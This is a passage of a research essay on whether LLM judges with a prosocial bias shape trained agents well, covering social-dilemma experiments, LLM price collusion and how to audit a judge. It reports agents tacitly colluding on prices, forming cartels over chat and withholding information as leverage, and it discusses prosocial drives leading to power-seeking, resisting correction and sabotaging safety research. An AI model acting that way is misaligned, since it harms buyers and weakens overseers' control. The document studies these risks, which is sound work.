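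Hammond and colleagues come closer to endorsing a change in agents' preferences. They suggest changing the training process or the human-written data to give agents cooperative dispositions and reduce those that lead to conflict, such as vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models, each playing the leaders of several countries, all escalated conflicts even when peaceful options were available.

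Reducing an agent's zero-sum thinking need not harm its principal. A negotiator who wrongly assumes that every gain for the buyer is a loss for the seller will miss trades that suit both, so correcting the error can help both. Reducing vengefulness takes more care, because agents often need to punish defectors to keep cooperation going. Hammond and colleagues regard vengefulness as a crude way to do this and would prefer punishments that do no unnecessary damage. They also trace both zero-sum thinking and vengefulness partly to human data. Supporters of prosocial bias value human writing as a source of fairness norms, but a judge that learned from it may also have learned to be vengeful.

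### What a contract leaves out

An alternative to changing the agents is to change the rules. Economists call this mechanism design, the search for rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that rules cannot always produce a good result on their own, because contracts are incomplete. Nobody can write a clause for every future situation, or enforce a clause that depends on facts nobody can prove.

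Suppose two fishing boats share a lake where fish breed quickly in some years and slowly in others. The best catch for each boat is 10 tonnes in a fast year and 4 in a slow one. Both crews can tell which kind of year it is, but neither could prove it to a court, so their contract has to set the same limit for every year. A limit of 4 tonnes makes them catch too little in fast years, a limit of 10 lets them overfish in slow years, and any limit in between does some of both.

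Huang and colleagues call each possible situation a state, and put states that the contract cannot distinguish into the same cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best for the group in all its states. The two kinds of year form such a cell. The loss from relying on a mechanism M, which they call the cooperation gap, is

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)].

Here W*(ω) is the greatest total payoff possible in state ω, and W(M, ω) is the greatest total that selfish agents can reach in a Nash equilibrium under the mechanism. E is the average over states, weighted by probability.

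By the theorem, this gap is positive for every mechanism that satisfies one assumption. Under this assumption, in some states with positive combined probability, no outcome that is best for the group is a Nash equilibrium. Selfish agents therefore fall short of the best total in those states and cannot exceed it in the others, so the average loss is positive. By a corollary, there is also a fixed positive amount below which no mechanism within the same limits can reduce the loss.

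The proof depends almost entirely on this assumption. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption fails if the contract can cover everything that matters, or if someone can offer unlimited payments for the right outcome. The theorem shows what follows from incomplete contracts, but it can't show that a particular market has them. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the ICML website also claims slightly less than the first version, replacing "no realistic mechanism" with "no common mechanism".

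Agents that care about the group's total payoff can close the gap. In the model, each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. With two players, this leads to the same choices as weighting the other player's payoff by a = λ/(1 + λ). Suppose that in a slow year each tonne above 4 earns the boat that takes it $3,000 but costs each boat $2,000 in future catches. A selfish boat takes each extra tonne because it gains $1,000, although the two boats together lose $1,000. Once λ exceeds 1 (equivalently, a exceeds 1/2), the boat stops at 4 tonnes in a slow year without any rule telling it to, and it still takes 10 in a fast year.

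This solution depends on several conditions. Every agent in the model has the same λ, so none can exploit the others' restraint. The agents must also know which state they are in. Good intentions would not help a crew that couldn't tell a slow year from a fast one, as the starvation of altruistic groups in Gupta and colleagues' fishery shows. And the model covers only games in which each cooperative act raises the total payoff whatever the others do. This excludes the stag hunt used earlier, because switching from hare to stag while the partner hunts hare cuts the total from 6 to 3. It also excludes some traffic-routing games in which, according to an earlier proof that Huang and colleagues mention, a similar form of altruism does harm.

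### Testing the argument on language models

Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt with an added choice between high and low effort. Contracts could depend on whether a player cooperated but not on its effort. The researchers told some players to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's total, and gave the rest neither instruction. Players had no contract, a contract they knew nobody would enforce, or one that a program enforced. The table gives average scores for reaching the outcome with the greatest total, where 100 is perfect.

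| Game and contract | Selfish instruction | No instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

The selfish players behaved as the theory predicts. Under enforced contracts, they chose the cooperative action 82% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98% in the stag hunt, but often made little effort. In the original games, which have no hidden effort, they fell only 16 points short of a perfect score, a difference that could be due to chance. Shirking reduced payoffs less than the scores suggest. Players under enforced contracts still earned 63% and 87% as much as prosocial players without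 contracts.

The near-perfect results in the last column are less informative because the researchers had told those players to maximise the total. The middle column is better evidence of what models do by default. Those players performed poorly without a contract, but an unenforced contract raised their score in the prisoner's dilemma from 9.2 to 88.7. Such a contract changes no payoffs, so players that cared only about their own payoff should have ignored it, but the models seem to have kept their word.

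That qualifies the paper's conclusion that most of these models are not prosocial by default. Huang and colleagues based this conclusion on play without contracts in the original games, where they estimated λ at 0.11 for GPT-5.4, at zero for three other models, and at 4.1 or more for the much older GPT-4o. These estimates measure concern for the total payoff, but a model can have little of that and still keep agreements. A tendency to keep agreements may be enough for a designer whose agents can talk to each other before they act.

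In a simulated fishery, the most prosocial group of agents gained about 120 units more in total than the least prosocial group, and its fish lasted four months longer. Unenforced contracts added only about 30 units. Enforced contracts reduced the gain by 28 units when the fish bred at a fixed rate, even though a perfect contract was possible in that case. The models set limits that were too strict and seldom revised them. Part of the prosocial agents' advantage therefore came from badly written contracts, which better drafting could fix, and not from the loss that the theorem shows is unavoidable.

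### Cooperation among agents that serve themselves

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach by telling every agent to maximise its own points and looking for arrangements that would make cooperation in each agent's interest. One advantage is that this doesn't rely on other developers' goodwill. The study tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. Without any such arrangement, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected.

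In one arrangement, repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players got new partners each round and saw records of those partners' past behaviour. Mediation let players hand their decision to a third party that published its plan in advance, for example, to cooperate if everyone delegated and defect otherwise. Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators' plans and the contracts.

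Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection among the six models. They began with equal shares and repeatedly increased the share of models that earned more, as if users were switching to them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff, equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
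| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition worked fairly well while partners stayed the same, but when partners changed every round, average payoff fell from 0.59 to 0.32 or less, even though players could see each other's records. More detailed records made the result worse. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with those who had no record yet, which is the opposite of what a reputation system is meant to encourage.

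The weak result for reputation comes from how the players behaved, not from the structure of the game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can support cooperation as an equilibrium if the records are full enough and further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which one the players will reach. A tendency to cooperate might help here, as it does in a stag hunt, by making players willing to cooperate first, though *CoopEval* did not test this.

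These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' theorem. The contracts in *CoopEval* could depend on everything that affected the payoffs, so they could make cooperation worthwhile even for agents with no concern for others, which contracts could not do in the games with hidden effort. The case for prosocial agents is therefore strongest where important conduct, such as how carefully an agent tested some code, is hard to observe. It is weaker in an auction or a payment system that records every relevant action. Some settings also lack a trusted mediator or a practical way to make side payments.

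### When reasoning models join the group

An agent that does well for its principal can still leave its group worse off. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) formed groups of four from two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1, the second of which reasons at length before it answers. In each of 10 rounds, a player could keep its points or contribute them to a fund, which they doubled and divided equally among the four players.

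Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions that it didn't match, but each additional o1 player lowered the group's total. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95% of the time, while o1 did so 20% of the time. GPT-4o then became less cooperative and o1 somewhat more so, until the group's cooperation rate settled below 50%.

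Choosing a model is therefore also a social dilemma. A principal who looks only at results within a mixed group would pick o1, but if every principal did so, they would all earn less than if they had all picked GPT-4o. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied the more successful agents, and the larger groups did very badly.

Li and Shirado attribute the decline to reasoning. When they made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before a single decision, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Comparisons between models are less clear. DeepSeek-V3, without explicit reasoning, cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with explicit reasoning, cooperated in 96 of 100. Newer models that don't reason also defected in *CoopEval*, so a designer can't make agents cooperative just by turning reasoning off.

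In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), players of a similar game chose before each round whether to join a group that could punish and reward its members or one that could not. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions up to 99% of the time and contributed about 19 of its 20 tokens. The reasoning model o1-mini chose it 28% of the time and contributed about 5. The cooperative models relied more on rewards than on punishments. Players in *CoopEval* could not opt out of the arrangement being tested, but where agents can opt out, a cooperative disposition may lead them to join.

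### Refusing help that costs nothing

Some failures to cooperate don't even benefit the agent. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. They instructed every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and a public directory listed which agent held each piece. A simple program that requested every piece it needed and fulfilled every request it received completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

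Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that number, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, most of them released in 2025, general ability did not predict performance. To find out why some models performed poorly, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table gives each result as a percentage of the program's result.

| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated |
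|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

When replies were automatic, o3 did nearly as well as the program, which shows it could ask for information and finish tasks. It failed when it had to answer others' requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually shared what it had but was poor at getting and using what it needed. A bias towards sharing would have helped o3 but done little for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

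Yadav and colleagues interpret the results for o3 and o3-mini as deliberate withholding, and they found that some models wrote in their reasoning about holding information back or using it as leverage. This explanation is doubtful for o3-mini, which answered about 95% of requests in the normal version. Its performance collapsed only when the system sent requests for every missing piece of information to every agent that held it, so it may have failed to keep up with the requests.

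A selfish agent has no reason to help or refuse here, because its payoff is the same either way. Any positive weight on the others' gain would lead it to help, and nobody could exploit this because the helper gives up nothing. In the experiment, a small bonus of about 10% for truthful sharing improved the models that had shared poorly, although the researchers offered it only to existing models and did not train any with it. A mild prosocial bias in a judge is easiest to defend for tasks like these, such as adding missing details to a colleague's ticket. Even then, a designer could get the same benefit from an explicit reward for sharing.

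### Whether cooperation survives selection

Cooperative dispositions make a system safer only if they last. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents are shaped by selection as well as training, because developers and users keep the systems that perform well and drop the rest. If they choose agents by how far they finish ahead of others, an agent benefits from its rivals' losses as much as from its own gains, so selection can favour spite.

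The evidence on whether cooperation persists is mixed. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which separate groups of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations inherited the more successful strategies. The Claude groups kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Cooperation in the GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, while in the Gemini groups it was unstable and often below 60%. Selection therefore did not always remove cooperation, but each group contained only one kind of model, so the Claude agents never faced selfish agents from another developer.

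The selection test in *CoopEval* did mix models. With no added rules, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated. It earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, and selection removed it. When the rules added repetition, mediation or contracts, selection made cooperation almost universal. The agents were still cooperating for their own benefit, so the test shows that good rules can preserve cooperative behaviour, but it doesn't show that they preserve concern for others. Selection also chose only among six fixed models, and agents that kept learning might have found ways around the rules.

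A prosocial bias in the reward does not fade during training, as a model's initial leaning can, but it lasts only as long as the developer keeps using the language model that judges the agents. If customers notice that their agents lose money, the developer has a commercial reason to replace that judge. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants researchers to study how robust such propensities are under further optimisation.

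The number of agents that must be cooperative depends on how their actions combine. An assistant that books one table instead of several helps whatever other assistants do, because it leaves the extra tables free. In a stag hunt, one prosocial agent can sometimes move a pair to the better equilibrium. But in Yadav and colleagues' tasks, one helpful agent alongside nine that withheld information would have achieved little, because the four pieces of information were usually split among several agents. Cooperation over shared resources can be even more fragile. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause a prosocial group to collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code or prompts for proof of prosociality before agreeing to work together, but they did not test this.

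### Whether prosocial drives could lead to power-seeking

Some people who worry about AI safety have a different objection to prosocial drives. An agent that wants a good outcome for society has a reason to gain money, influence and control, because these help with almost any large goal. It might also resist correction if it believes this would make the outcome worse. These critics therefore consider an obedient agent safer than a benevolent one, even if the obedient agent sometimes bargains too hard.

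*AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, takes this objection seriously but argues that developers can largely avoid the risk. Forethought wants AI systems to do some good that nobody asked for, as a city planner might raise a flood risk outside their brief. It proposes building this behaviour from virtues, rules and simple habits instead of goals. An agent with the rule "proactively flag large risks" has nothing more to do once it has told someone, whereas an agent with the goal of minimising risk always has more to do, and more power would help it do so.

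Forethought suggests further safeguards. Developers can limit prosocial drives to particular contexts, which gives copies of a system less of a common purpose and makes it harder for them to collude in taking control. Developers can also rank the drives below honesty, obedience to the law and acceptance of human correction, train them less over long tasks, or put them in the system's written instructions, where others can read them. Forethought admits that most of these measures reduce the benefits. For example, an agent that follows rules may do less good in unforeseen situations.

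It also admits that prosocial drives could hide warning signs. Catching an AI sabotaging safety research is now strong evidence that it has dangerous motives, but an AI with prosocial drives might sincerely believe that the research would do harm. A strict ban on sabotage and deception would keep such behaviour recognisable as a fault, although the motive would still be less certain.

A judge's accidental bias meets few of Forethought's conditions. Forethought wants companies to choose uncontroversial drives and publish them, partly so that no company can slip its own agenda into its products. But neither the designer nor the user may know that an accidental bias exists. Training also reinforces the bias on every task the judge scores, however long. Rewarding the other side's gains teaches an agent something closer to a goal than to a rule. A bonus for approved acts is more like a rule, but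 an agent may give up a win to earn it. Rewarding the other side's gains therefore does less damage in competitive games but raises more concern about power-seeking.

Forethought's last suggestion is to give prosocial drives to systems that deal with the public but leave them out of some systems that developers use internally, including for evaluation, because an internal system could corrupt the next generation of models. A judge that scores training episodes does this kind of internal work. The judge would then have no social preferences of its own, and the designer would specify in its instructions whatever consideration for others the agent is supposed to learn.

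## When agents cooperate at the expense of others

Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents involved but harms people outside the group. For example, when two shops stop undercutting each other, their customers pay higher prices. Selfish agents can also harm people other than their principals, and the case for cooperative agents rests on preventing that kind of harm.

### Two sellers and their buyers

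Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each decides how much to sell, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. Economists call this a Cournot game. If one seller expects the other to sell 4 units, its profit from selling q units is q(8 − q), which is highest when q is also 4. The Nash equilibrium is therefore for each to sell 4 units.

Now suppose each seller's reward is the two sellers' joint profit. If they sell Q units in total, that profit is Q(12 − Q), which is highest when Q is 6, or 3 units each. The table also shows the buyers' surplus, which is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay.

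| Each seller's reward | Units each | Price | Profit each | Buyers' surplus | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Joint profit | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

The sellers gain 4 between them and the buyers lose 14. The joint reward looks prosocial only because it leaves the buyers out.

For the sellers, this is a social dilemma like the others. If one sells 3 units, the other can earn 20.25 by selling 4.5, which cuts the first seller's profit to 13.5. A researcher who recorded only the sellers' payoffs would count their restraint as successful cooperation.

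A weaker bias has a smaller effect in the same direction. If each seller gives the other's profit half the weight of its own, each sells about 3.4 units and the buyers' surplus falls to 23.5. If only one seller has this bias, it sells 2.4 units and its selfish rival sells 4.8. The biased seller earns 11.5 instead of 16, the rival earns 23, and the buyers' surplus is about 26. The bias harms the seller's principal and the buyers and benefits only the competitor.

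### Language models that keep prices high

Language models can keep prices high without any reward for cooperation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices, its own sales and profit, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It did not know the demand formula, could not send messages, and was not told that its competitor was also a program. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperation.

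Fish and colleagues compared two endings to the prompt. One was a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other was a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, defined here as the Nash equilibrium of a single period. Prices were higher with the first prompt, and profits were close to what a monopolist owning both products would earn. The results held when they repeated the GPT-4 test with the newer GPT-5.2.

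In their plans, the agents sometimes warned against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings affected prices, the researchers reset the runs to earlier periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. Both replacements also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence that concern about price wars raises prices, although the effect in a single period is small.

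Agents that can talk may collude openly. In a simulated auction described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from several developers had the single goal of maximising their profit and could use a chat channel. They used it to form cartels and agree on minimum prices, which competition law forbids firms to do. The silent coordination in the GPT-4 experiments is harder to prohibit because antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. A judge that penalised agents only for illegal conduct could therefore leave buyers paying nearly monopoly prices.

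### Markets with different sellers

Real competitors use different models, instructions and data, which might make silent coordination harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a similar market with an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The prompt set each agent's patience: patient agents had a discount factor γ of 0.95 for future profits, and impatient ones had γ of 0, so only the current period counted. Each condition had ten runs.

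| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| One without data on the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One replaced by a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |

Differences in patience and data reduced collusion, but a difference in model size did not. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with an older kind of pricing algorithm that kept learning, the two never settled on a stable price, and the lower of their final prices averaged 8% above the competitive level.

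They also report that collusion weakened as the number of patient sellers grew, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. These figures are too low because they all use the competitive price for two sellers as the baseline. Using the same demand formula, Lee calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers, so their average price of $1.63 was about 23% above it. Adding sellers did make it harder to settle on a price, and five sellers never settled on one within 1,000 periods.

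Lee studied markets of four sellers run by small, inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. He set them to minimal reasoning, prompted them to maximise long-run profit, and ran 11 combinations 20 times each. In the table, a profit of 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. For buyers' surplus, 1 is the competitive level and 0 is the monopoly level.

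| Models in the market | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Buyers sometimes did badly even when sellers' profits were low. GPT-5 Nano's prices drifted so high that many buyers bought nothing, which left both buyers and sellers worse off than under a monopoly. Anyone who looked only at sellers' profits would have mistaken this for fierce competition.

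Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers either. Adding Gemini tended to raise prices because it started at high prices, while the market with one of each of the four models ended up close to competitive. Most differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance, and the clearest is the price drop in the four-model market.

The seller that kept prices up often gained the least. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. That gap was enough to shift profit from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller, in an amount equal to about a quarter of the extra profit available from collusion. As in the two-seller example, restraint cost buyers money and benefited a competitor at the principal's expense.

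### Fear of price wars or a preference for fair shares

Sellers may keep prices high because they expect a price cut to start a price war that would reduce their future profits. They may also keep prices high because they consider equal shares fair, even when this costs them money. Designers need to know which reason applies, because a self-interested agent would still avoid price wars if they removed a preference for fairness from its reward.

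The effect of patience is more informative than the instruction to maximise profit, which does not rule out a bias towards fairness. Keppo and colleagues told impatient agents to ignore future profits, but not to ignore their competitor's welfare. Agents that cared strongly about their competitor should therefore still have charged more than the competitive price, yet two impatient agents charged almost exactly that price.

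Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the format of the market data also affects the prices agents set. In their study, agents sold identical products and buyers all chose the cheapest. Agents that saw every past price and chose a new one each period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their results, and periodically chose probabilities for a range of prices, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. A fixed concern for other sellers would not easily explain this difference.

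Some agents seem to have kept prices high out of habit. In Lee's markets, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. When a rival newly undercut them after the first 30 periods, these sellers lowered their price only about one time in five. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it hurt both sellers and buyers.

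The main evidence for fairness comes from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), in which two Gemini Pro agents played a Cournot game with the same structure as the two-seller example, but with 15 in place of 12. Both agents began at the equilibrium quantity of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round, and the other followed in the third. By the fifth round both had settled on 3.75, the quantity that maximises their joint profit, and each agent's profit had risen from 25 to about 28.

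Yao and colleagues explain such choices with a formula that adds a share, θ, of the other agent's payoff to the agent's own and subtracts a penalty for unequal quantities. The share θ plays the same role as the weight a in the earlier calculations. Their estimate of θ rose from 0 to 1 as the agents began to cooperate. When the researchers forced one agent to raise its quantity, the other's θ fell to 0, then recovered once the first agent cut back. In the final round, an agent stopped cooperating and chose the quantity that maximised its own profit. As with Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, this looks more like self-interested reciprocity than a preference for fair shares.

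The formula also can't distinguish fairness from retaliation. When the researchers forced the first agent's quantity up to 5.625, the other agent chose 5, although about 4.7 would have been most profitable. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to a dislike of unequal quantities, but a slight wish to reduce the first agent's profit or a return to the starting quantity would explain it equally well.

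A second game, in which agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, has a different problem. Yao and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that they would all save money if they lowered their bids together, and advised them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents' cooperation shows that they could follow this advice, but it doesn't show that they would have cooperated without it. When told instead to consider only the current round, the agents played the Nash equilibrium.

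The network game also shows that a total payoff can leave out some of those affected. If two users value the capacity equally and each lowers its bid from 0.5 to 0.1, each still gets half the capacity, and each user's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The network's income falls from 1.0 to 0.2, so the users' entire gain comes from the network. Yao and colleagues count only the users' payoffs when they call this result socially optimal.

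They base their conclusion that fairness is central on the agents' written reasoning. The passage they print from the network game mentions equal profits but mainly compares the agent's own earnings under different bids. They also found that cooperation broke down in larger groups when agents could see only the total of everyone's choices, even though that total was enough to calculate their payoffs. They take this as further evidence of fairness, but reciprocity also tends to fail when agents can't identify defectors.

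Written reasoning can suggest a cause but can't establish one. Both Keppo and colleagues and Lee treat it only as description. In Lee's data, DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of periods and Claude in 4%, yet the all-Claude markets were far more collusive. DeepSeek may have mentioned price wars more often because it was fighting them. Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed the text and measured the effect on prices. Researchers could test fairness in a similar way by inserting a sentence about equal shares into an agent's plan in a single-round game, where fear of retaliation could not produce the same result.

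On this evidence, prosocial bias is not the main cause of high prices among language-model sellers. The sellers charge high prices even when prompted only to seek profit, and those prices largely disappear when future profits no longer count. Removing the bias from a judge would therefore not prevent collusion.

A biased judge could still raise prices in markets where self-interested agents would have competed. Self-interested sellers need patience and information about each other's prices to collude, but a reward that includes a competitor's profit encourages restraint without either. In the two-seller example, it reduces output even if the sellers meet only once.

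### Counting the buyers

Supporters of prosocial bias can reply that a judge concerned for everyone, including buyers, would oppose collusion. Whether it would depends on how much weight it gives the buyers. Suppose each seller's reward is its own profit, plus a times the other seller's profit, plus b times the buyers' surplus. In the two-seller example, each then sells

q = 12 / (3 + a − 2b).

If b is half of a, each sells the competitive quantity of 4. If b is smaller, they sell less and buyers lose. The threshold is half because one extra unit lowers the price by 1, which costs the other seller about 1 on each unit it sells but saves buyers about 1 on each unit they buy from either seller. With ten sellers, b has to be nine tenths of a to keep sales at the competitive quantity, because each seller's competitors sell nine of every ten units.

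Giving everyone equal weight causes a different problem. When a and b are both 1, each seller offers 6 units, the price falls to zero and the buyers' surplus is 72. This is the highest possible total surplus, but the sellers earn nothing. A company would not want such an agent, and in a real market with fixed costs, a company using one could not stay in business.

The judge would also need to know about people who don't appear in the transcript. A record of the sellers' prices and quantities does not show how many buyers went without, or what they would have paid. It also may not show whether the sellers are colluding. In the example, two colluding sellers with no costs each sell 3 units at a price of 6. If each unit cost 3 to make, two competing sellers would choose the same price and quantities, so a judge that didn't know the costs could not tell the two cases apart.

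The wording of a transcript could also mislead a judge. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude used forms of "cooperate" or "coordinate" in about half of their plans and notes, and described the market as stable even more often. A judge that approves of acts labelled cooperative might reward this conduct, yet condemn it if someone called it a cartel. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no and called such price-setting illegal and unethical, although GPT-4 had set near-monopoly prices in their experiment.

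None of these pricing experiments trained sellers on a judge's score that included the buyers' welfare. The nearest test, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), repeated the design of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried several ways to lower prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents with the more collusive prompt averaged 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. A penalty that grew with the amount and duration of overcharging reduced it to 0.08, even though the agents saw only their profit after the penalty and did not know the formula. Adding a third seller that priced randomly near the two-seller competitive level pushed prices below the three-seller competitive level. These results are preliminary because each condition had only seven runs.

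By Lee's account, *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that in markets where agents choose quantities, a prompt forbidding collusion did not reduce it, while an external enforcement mechanism did. Changing the payoffs seems to work better than asking agents to behave well, which gives some support to putting buyers' losses into the reward. But Garra could calculate overcharging exactly because he had written the demand formula, while a judge reading a transcript from a real market would have to estimate the overcharge.

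## How designers can correct the bias, and what correction may cost

Before training an agent, a designer can test which way a judge tends to err by collecting a few hundred verdicts on invented episodes. This takes far fewer resources than training the agent on a biased reward.

### Auditing the judge

The audit needs pairs of episodes with known payoffs. Suppose players A and B divide 10 points, and the agent being trained plays A. In one episode A gets 7 and B gets 3, and in the other each gets 5. The first episode is better if the objective is to maximize A's points, and the second is better if the objective is an equal split. The designer gives the judge both transcripts, using the same prompt as in training, and records which one it scores higher.

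Designers can tell prosocial bias from general inaccuracy by having the judge compare the same pairs of episodes under both objectives. A generally inaccurate judge makes about as many mistakes under one objective as the other, while a judge with a prosocial bias makes more when the lopsided episode is the right answer. The figures below are invented and cover 200 pairs with varied payoffs.

| Transcripts | Wrong when A's points count | Wrong when equality counts | Difference |
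|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 62 (31%) | 10 (5%) | 26 points |
| Neutral action names | 34 (17%) | 12 (6%) | 11 points |

In the original transcripts, the moves have names like "compromise" and "hold firm". Renaming them "action 1" and "action 2" reduces the difference from 26 points to 11, so more than half of this judge's leaning came from the names. The remaining 11 points are probably not due to chance, which would move the difference by only about 6 points either way with 200 pairs.

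The designer should also swap the players' roles, so that whoever made the opening offer as A now makes it as B. Otherwise a judge that favours the first speaker could look generous or tough. Running the test again with no stated objective shows the judge's default. If the judge prefers the even split in, say, 78% of pairs, a vague prompt will probably teach the agent to split evenly.

Designers can use transfers to measure the form and strength of the bias. They ask the judge to compare outcomes with and without a transfer in which A gives up 1 point and B gains k points, and raise k until the judge prefers the transfer. If that happens between k = 3 and k = 4, the judge gives B's payoff between 1/4 and 1/3 of the weight of A's. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, any weight above 1/4 trains an agent to cooperate with defectors, so this judge would make the agent exploitable. Repeating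 the test with A ahead and with A behind shows whether the judge rewards B's gain or a smaller gap between the two. If it prefers transfers only when A is ahead, it is penalizing inequality.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, with the model as a player rather than a judge. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. They named the moves LEFT, RIGHT, WEST and so on, asked for a choice in each role, and used six sets of payoffs. GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after cooperation and 2% of the time after defection. When they kept the payoffs but used instructions that an earlier team had written for human subjects, it cooperated 95% of the time after defection. A designer therefore learns little from an audit unless it uses the exact prompt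 that the judge will be given in training.

GPT-4o's choices also barely changed when a point was worth $5,000 instead of $0.50, or when cooperation paid relatively more, whereas people cooperated more as the payoff for cooperating rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have followed a fixed rule to cooperate where possible. Designers who audit a model with only one set of payoffs could mistake such a rule for a weight on the other player's gain.

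### Telling the judge what to reward

The easiest remedy is a better prompt, one that specifies whose payoff counts, that competition is permitted, and where the limits are. The car seller might write that the agent's score depends on the sale price, that it may open high, refuse offers and walk away, and that it loses marks only for abuse or for false statements about the car. If the prompt doesn't state that such tactics are allowed, the judge has to infer whether a hard bargain breaks a norm, and a prosocial bias can affect that inference.

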